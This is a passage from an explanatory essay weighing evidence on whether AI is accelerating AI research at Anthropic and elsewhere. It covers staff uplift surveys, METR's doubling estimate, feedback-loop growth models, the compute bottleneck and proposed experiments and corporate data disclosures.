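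The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Software that improves 2.5 times as fast also uses up the easy ideas 2.5 times as fast. To sustain the new pace, research effort, measured on a logarithmic scale, has to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Hiring and chip purchases still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference, and its uplift has to keep rising. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed today is about tenfold.

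By a rough calculation, the uplift needed in the starting case grows by the same factor every four months as research effort used to grow in a year. After four months at the new pace, the required uplift rises from 6.25 to 12.5 if effort used to double each year, or to about 19 if it used to triple. Both are above Cotra's tenfold figure, which fits a shorter or more gradual acceleration.

After a year, the requirement would be 50-fold in the first case and almost 170-fold in the second. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. If these assumptions are roughly right, AI labor alone can't have sustained a doubled pace since October 2025. That supports METR's view that other factors mattered early on, though another possible explanation is that the index exaggerates the acceleration.

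Cotra's tenfold uplift is also greater than what each researcher would gain from a team of ten, because teams duplicate work and need coordination. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days of work done for each day that passes outside.

### What staff report and what their code suggests

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the figure closely matches the tenfold estimate, but the estimates in the table run from 2.6 to 16, so a match with one near the upper end doesn't confirm much.

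People can also misjudge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, so the error may be smaller today. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's reliance on an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

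The wording of the question also matters, because someone who answers "four times" may only mean that they produce four times as much code. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for this gain to be comparable with Cotra's figure, the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. It calls that level of usefulness very unlikely.

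Code output gives a separate estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's July 2026 note on the figure, Thomas Kwa estimates what it implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then:

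uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimate changes by only about 3% as σ, which measures how well code can replace other kinds of work, goes from 0.5 to 2. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will have moved time away from coding. AI must then have sped up coding by far more than eight times to produce so much code, and that speed-up would have freed plenty of time for everything else.

The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. A share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In the 2025 trial, the code developers added with AI was perhaps 1.8 times as long, though that estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for the longer code, and for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, but other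 METR staff disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

Reversing Cotra's first two steps shows what each figure would mean for the overall pace. The ranges in the last column assume that software supplied between half and two thirds of past progress.

| Evidence | Uplift | Overall pace it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2 | 1.1–1.3× |
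| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5–1.7× |
| Kwa's estimates from Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026 | 2.3–2.9 | 1.3–1.5× |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2–2.6× |

These figures are not adjusted for ideas getting harder to find, so they are probably a little high. Only the Slack polls imply a doubling. Kwa's estimates are close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, but they cover an earlier period and exclude help with non-coding work. Code per person had also been rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times, so the uplift could have been well above 3 by October.

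### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

A company that goes from one year of progress per year to two, and stays there, has sped up once. That might barely count as an explosion on the loosest definition, which is several years of progress in one. It wouldn't be a software-only explosion, though, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing the whole time. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year, even without AI labor. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would have to keep rising without growth in compute.

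Cunningham and colleagues' test for this adds up the strengths of two feedback loops, one that runs directly from algorithms to further discoveries and one that runs through AI's capabilities. With training compute and human labor fixed, acceleration sustains itself if:

a + (b × c) > 1

- a is the percentage change in the speed of discovery when algorithms get 1% better and AI's capabilities stay the same.
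- b is the percentage change in that speed when AI gets 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage rise in AI's capabilities when algorithms get 1% better.

Suppose a is 0.3 and b × c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so AI speeds up its own improvement, but the effect fades. If b then doubled because AI could do more of the research, the total would be 1.3 and growth would accelerate. Growth at the same company can therefore start to accelerate without any change in how fast ideas get harder to find.

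To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three measurable parts:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the return to research, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last part at 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Each index point must then raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives their 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

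Their estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much AI helps people, who are only one input to research. If labor counts for half of research effort, the gain per point falls to a little over 4%.

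So the loop was between about a quarter and half as strong as it would need to be. But the threshold depends on r, which is uncertain. If r is 1.4, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's three estimates, the threshold falls from 15% to 11%. If r is 2, it falls to 7.7%, and the 9% estimate would be enough. If r is 0.7, it rises to 22%.

The average since early 2025 may also be out of date. Reported uplift tripled from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026. Assuming the reports are right and research effort rises as fast as uplift, effort grew by more than 15% per index point if the index rose by seven points or less in that time. If labor counts for only half of effort, the index would have to have risen by less than four points for effort to grow that fast. Lifland and colleagues infer that each index point has recently added more uplift than the one before. That would move Anthropic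 closer to the threshold, but the March and October figures come from different kinds of survey, so the apparent tripling is weak evidence.

### Three explanations for the same data

Cotra thinks a compounding loop has begun, as do Lifland and colleagues. If so, a graph of index scores over time should eventually become a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR's public data don't show that. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend and suggest a lasting rise in the pace. But a compounding loop would make the slope keep rising, not just double once, and a year of data from one company's models is too little to show this.

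If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Other evidence is more favorable to the loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

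Coding tools may instead have given researchers a large one-time gain. By Amdahl's law, if an idea takes two days to implement and one day to test, even instant coding makes the cycle only three times as fast. Progress would then gradually slow again as ideas got harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt." It can happen when AI improves only part of the process. If two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that part were free, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

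Anthropic shows signs of such a limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even nontechnical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response, which could relieve the bottleneck. If they can safely read a smaller share of the output each year, the gain could continue for much longer than a one-time improvement in coding.

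The index itself could also account for part of the acceleration. AECI measures well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of its benchmarks. AI progress may have doubled in speed on tasks like these but sped up much less on open-ended work. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's estimate supports.

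Even so, improvement in the narrow set of capabilities that help improve algorithms could be enough to drive the loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate these from the broader capabilities that matter to the economy. If better algorithms come mostly from experiments with clear scores, AI could keep speeding up AI R&D while improving slowly elsewhere. If better algorithms depend more on judgment, the index overstates how useful each new model is to researchers, and the loop is weaker than the 9% estimate suggests.

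## What evidence would change each side's mind

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's plausible range starts at about 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5.

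Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. jefftk (2026) writes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, partly in response to the report.

These changes of mind were mostly about how soon AI will automate research. Evidence on that question is much less useful for judging whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

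### Two conditions set in advance

An April 2026 Redwood Research post specified unusually precisely what would change its author's forecasts. It discussed a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The author guessed that the true gain was about 1.55-fold. If it were really fourfold, the author's median forecast for AI that automates coding would fall from four years to about 1.3, and for parity between AI and human researchers from five years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along, not from expecting faster progress from the same starting point.

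The post also converts uplift into overall progress. It gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and assumes that software supplies two thirds of AI progress:

software speed-up = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

overall speed-up = (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.77

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR found, it sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times. The condition has therefore just been met on METR's central estimates. Thomas Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift from Anthropic's code falls short of it, and Cotra's tenfold estimate far exceeds it.

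Redwood expected a credible measurement of uplift to change other people's forecasts too. Some Anthropic staff would lengthen their timelines if the figure were much lower than they thought, and some skeptics would shorten theirs if it were high. But people also disagree about how much a given uplift would speed up overall progress. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 under Redwood's formula, and the author thinks it takes about 8 under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had said that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or 40 if it observed 4.

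The other condition is the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR finds that plausible.

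### Why Patel changed sides

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. By Patel's account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024, and reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began solving open research problems and then solved a Millennium Prize problem. Models now make discoveries in mathematics by connecting ideas from different fields. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much couldn't do this.

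Patel also cites METR's report and data from AI companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

This is good evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems and that researchers find it useful. It is weaker evidence for Patel's further claim that automated research would compress many years of progress into one. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method takes chips, so success in mathematics doesn't show that researchers can make progress without chips for such tests. OpenAI's spending figures measure how much AI its researchers use, but they don't measure how much more those researchers discover.

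### What would count against the skeptics

Lambert would reconsider after a foundational breakthrough that took real imagination, but this is hard for outsiders to check because a company could keep it secret. Besiroglu's threshold of $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI is easy to check, and the company has reached about a tenth of it. However, revenue depends on how widely customers use AI, so passing the threshold would show rapid economic change but not that software alone had caused it.

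Naam relies on current data, so better data could undermine the argument. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, each point on the capabilities index must raise research productivity by 15%. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam argues, each point raises it by only about 1.5% to 3%. A careful measurement near Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate of 9% would suggest that Naam overestimates the gap, and one above 15% would mean there is no gap.

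Narayanan argues that no step from delegating tasks to an explosion guarantees the next, which makes his argument harder to test with one number. The most direct test would be a company where AI chose, ran and interpreted experiments with little human help. If the company's models then improved much faster, Narayanan's expectation of gradual change would look wrong, and if they didn't, that would be strong evidence against the proponents.

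Discussing their essay on software progress, a writer at Epoch AI suggested asking whether training compute efficiency would improve by more than five orders of magnitude in under a year. A reader objected that this tests whether progress is fast, not whether compute holds it back. The writer agreed and changed the question to how much less likely such an improvement is because of limits on training and experiment compute.

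Another reader doubted an explosion because there may be fewer easy gains left by the time AI automates research. Companies may by then have spent tens of billions of dollars building practice tasks for every kind of office work. The reader also noted that in the past five years, a new source of progress had appeared whenever the old one seemed to be slowing. If new sources keep appearing after companies have spent that money, this argument against an explosion will be weaker.

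### Experiments that could separate the two sides

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from modeling existing data, and propose experiments instead.

They would test the compute bottleneck by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labor to compute as a company whose workforce has grown a hundredfold with no added compute. The table shows what the CES formula predicts if labor and compute start with equal weights.

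| σ | Progress with a tenth of the compute | Progress with a hundredth | Implied speed-up from 100 times the labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 18% of normal | 2% | 2× |
| 0.71 | 24% | 4% | 4× |
| 0.83 | 28% | 6% | 6× |
| 1.00 | 32% | 10% | 10× |

Results near the bottom of the table would favor proponents, and results near the top would favor skeptics. A tenfold cut in compute would produce only a small difference between the cases, so a trial with only a few teams could easily miss it. A hundredfold cut would make the difference clearer, but researchers used to plentiful chips might do badly until they adapted, which would make compute look more important than it is. Teams with little compute might also find methods that don't work in large models, which would make compute look less important than it is. Checking those methods requires a full-scale training run, which Ho and Whitfill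 acknowledge few organizations can afford.

The second proposal is to vary training data and algorithms separately and measure how much each improves the model. Patel and Han have done this with small models. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is hard to compare across models trained on different data. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Patel estimates that the chips cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000.

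Ho and Whitfill say they might think an explosion less likely if data turned out to play a large role. But that result wouldn't resolve the disagreement if, as Greenblatt thinks, automated researchers could make many of the same improvements. A more useful experiment would be to give AI agents a fixed collection of human writing and measure how long they could keep improving the training data they made from it. Continued gains would favor proponents, and an early plateau would favor skeptics. Patel and Han didn't test AI-written data, but they warn that pretraining progress will stall if the benefits of such data are limited.

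Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to train models of many sizes with and without an innovation and measure how much compute it saves at each size. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If most innovations save about the same amount at every size, an automated company could learn what it needs from small runs. If the best ones save much more at large sizes, as in Davidson's example, skeptics have a stronger case, unless small runs already show the savings growing.

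Gundlach and colleagues did a study of this kind, but on methods already known to work. A better test would include ideas that researchers dropped after disappointing small runs. If some of those ideas worked well in large models, small experiments would be a poor guide.

### Data that companies could publish

Davidson asks AI companies to publish how well this year's methods perform with last year's compute. This comparison is needed to remove the effect of larger training runs from estimates of r.

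Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a rough way to interpret the results. They imply that research effort grows by 1.15 a year on a natural-log scale, so r exceeds 1 only if software improves by more than e^1.15, or about 3.2-fold, a year. If σ is 1, compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, and the supply of chips stops growing, r must exceed about 3, which requires software to improve roughly 30-fold a year. Even if the rumored tenfold gains held up at fixed compute, they would exceed the first threshold but not the second, so each side could cite them until someone measured the compute bottleneck.

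Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far automation has gone and what it is doing. Four of them bear closely on an explosion:

- how much less compute AI needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance, in both training and use
- the number of researchers and how widely their performance varies
- how a company divides its compute between research activities
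- compute's share of all spending on AI R&D

They consider the last three relatively easy to collect. They suggest that companies report the two about compute to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

Proponents expect companies that automate AI research to shift compute toward running AI systems internally. The size of that shift would be evidence about whether research labor or experiments limit progress more. A company has reason to keep moving chips from experiments to AI researchers as long as the chips add more to progress there. If companies stop early, experiments are probably the scarcer input, as skeptics expect. Compute's share of spending is harder to interpret because it would also rise if training runs became more expensive.

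Companies already publish a lot of data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures on staff productivity, AI's role in development, oversight of its agents and the resources they use. It notes that neither company it discusses has proposed thresholds for such measures that would trigger limits. Kaplan also disclosed Anthropic's pretraining losses on December 4. OpenAI has published losses for 13 models, success rates for its agents and data on its researchers' use of AI.

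Much of this evidence is too general to settle the dispute. Anthropic's study of its own automation covers 378 kinds of task, but the company published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use it to measure capability. The most important number in Tadepalli's model, the estimate of efficiency, relies mainly on prices for a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. A leading company could probably make a better estimate from its own records.

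Some of the missing data clearly exist, because Anthropic showed them to METR before redacting them from the public report.

### Where each dispute stands

| Disputed point | What to observe | Proponents expect | Skeptics expect | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to research | Software gains at fixed compute, compared with growth in research effort | Software grows faster | Software grows more slowly | Most central estimates of r are near or above 1, but most ranges extend below it |
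| Compute bottleneck | Progress by teams with a hundredth of their usual compute | At least 6% of normal | 4% or less | Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict |
| Small experiments | Whether ideas that do best in small runs also do best in large ones | Often enough to keep progress going | Not for the most valuable ideas | Scale-dependent changes explain most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from small models |
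| Research judgment | Whether AI invents training methods that work in the largest models | Yes, after practice on research with clear scores | People will still have to choose problems and interpret results | The best method in Epoch AI's test achieved 15% of the human method's gain |
| Room for improvement | How far software improves before gains become much harder | At least five orders of magnitude | About one, according to Erdil and Barnett | Only rough estimates exist |
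| Research or wide use | Which work AI automates first | AI research | Much ordinary work before or alongside research | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's R&D, and the wider economy seems far behind |
| Strength of the loop | The pace of progress while training compute grows steadily | It keeps rising | It rises once, then levels off or slows | It has roughly doubled at Anthropic, but a year of data can't show whether it is still rising |

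### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google. But if engineers spent as long checking AI's code as they used to spend writing their own, the share could reach 100% without any speed-up. Redwood warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than making every researcher ten times as fast. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI can also overstate the speed-up, since people do some low-value tasks only because AI has made them easy.

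Anthropic's faster progress may have a simpler explanation than AI doing research. nostalgebraist points out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page started in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up this way until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's might have doubled later because the benefit of reasoning training arrived late. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

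If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should continue at its new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should accelerate again at Anthropic and also at other companies that use AI heavily in research.

Even the size of the change depends on how one fits the trend line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

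OpenAI's pretraining losses seem to show a second acceleration at the company. Cotra and Denain report that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Reasoning training can't directly explain this, because it comes after pretraining. But gw treats delayed human research as the default explanation. The test data also came from OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of text.

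Pretraining loss can also stay flat while capabilities improve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A company's loss curve could therefore be flat even while progress is accelerating. The curve could also fall without AI being the cause.

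### Could the answer come in time?

Before AI automates research, researchers could measure the compute bottleneck, the reliability of small experiments and the growth of efficiency. They can't observe how an automated company would perform with a fixed number of chips until such a company exists. Even then, the company would probably keep buying chips, so researchers would have to estimate how much of its progress came from software.

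There may be little time for the earlier measurements. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If AI took over most of the research and no such burst followed, that would count against the proponents' view.

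An explosion could also be too fast for outside researchers to study while it happened. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. In Forethought's median case, progress accelerates for only about two and a half months after full automation, so a similar study begun on the first day would finish at about the time the acceleration stopped. Outsiders could keep up only if companies were already collecting and sharing the data, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to start now.
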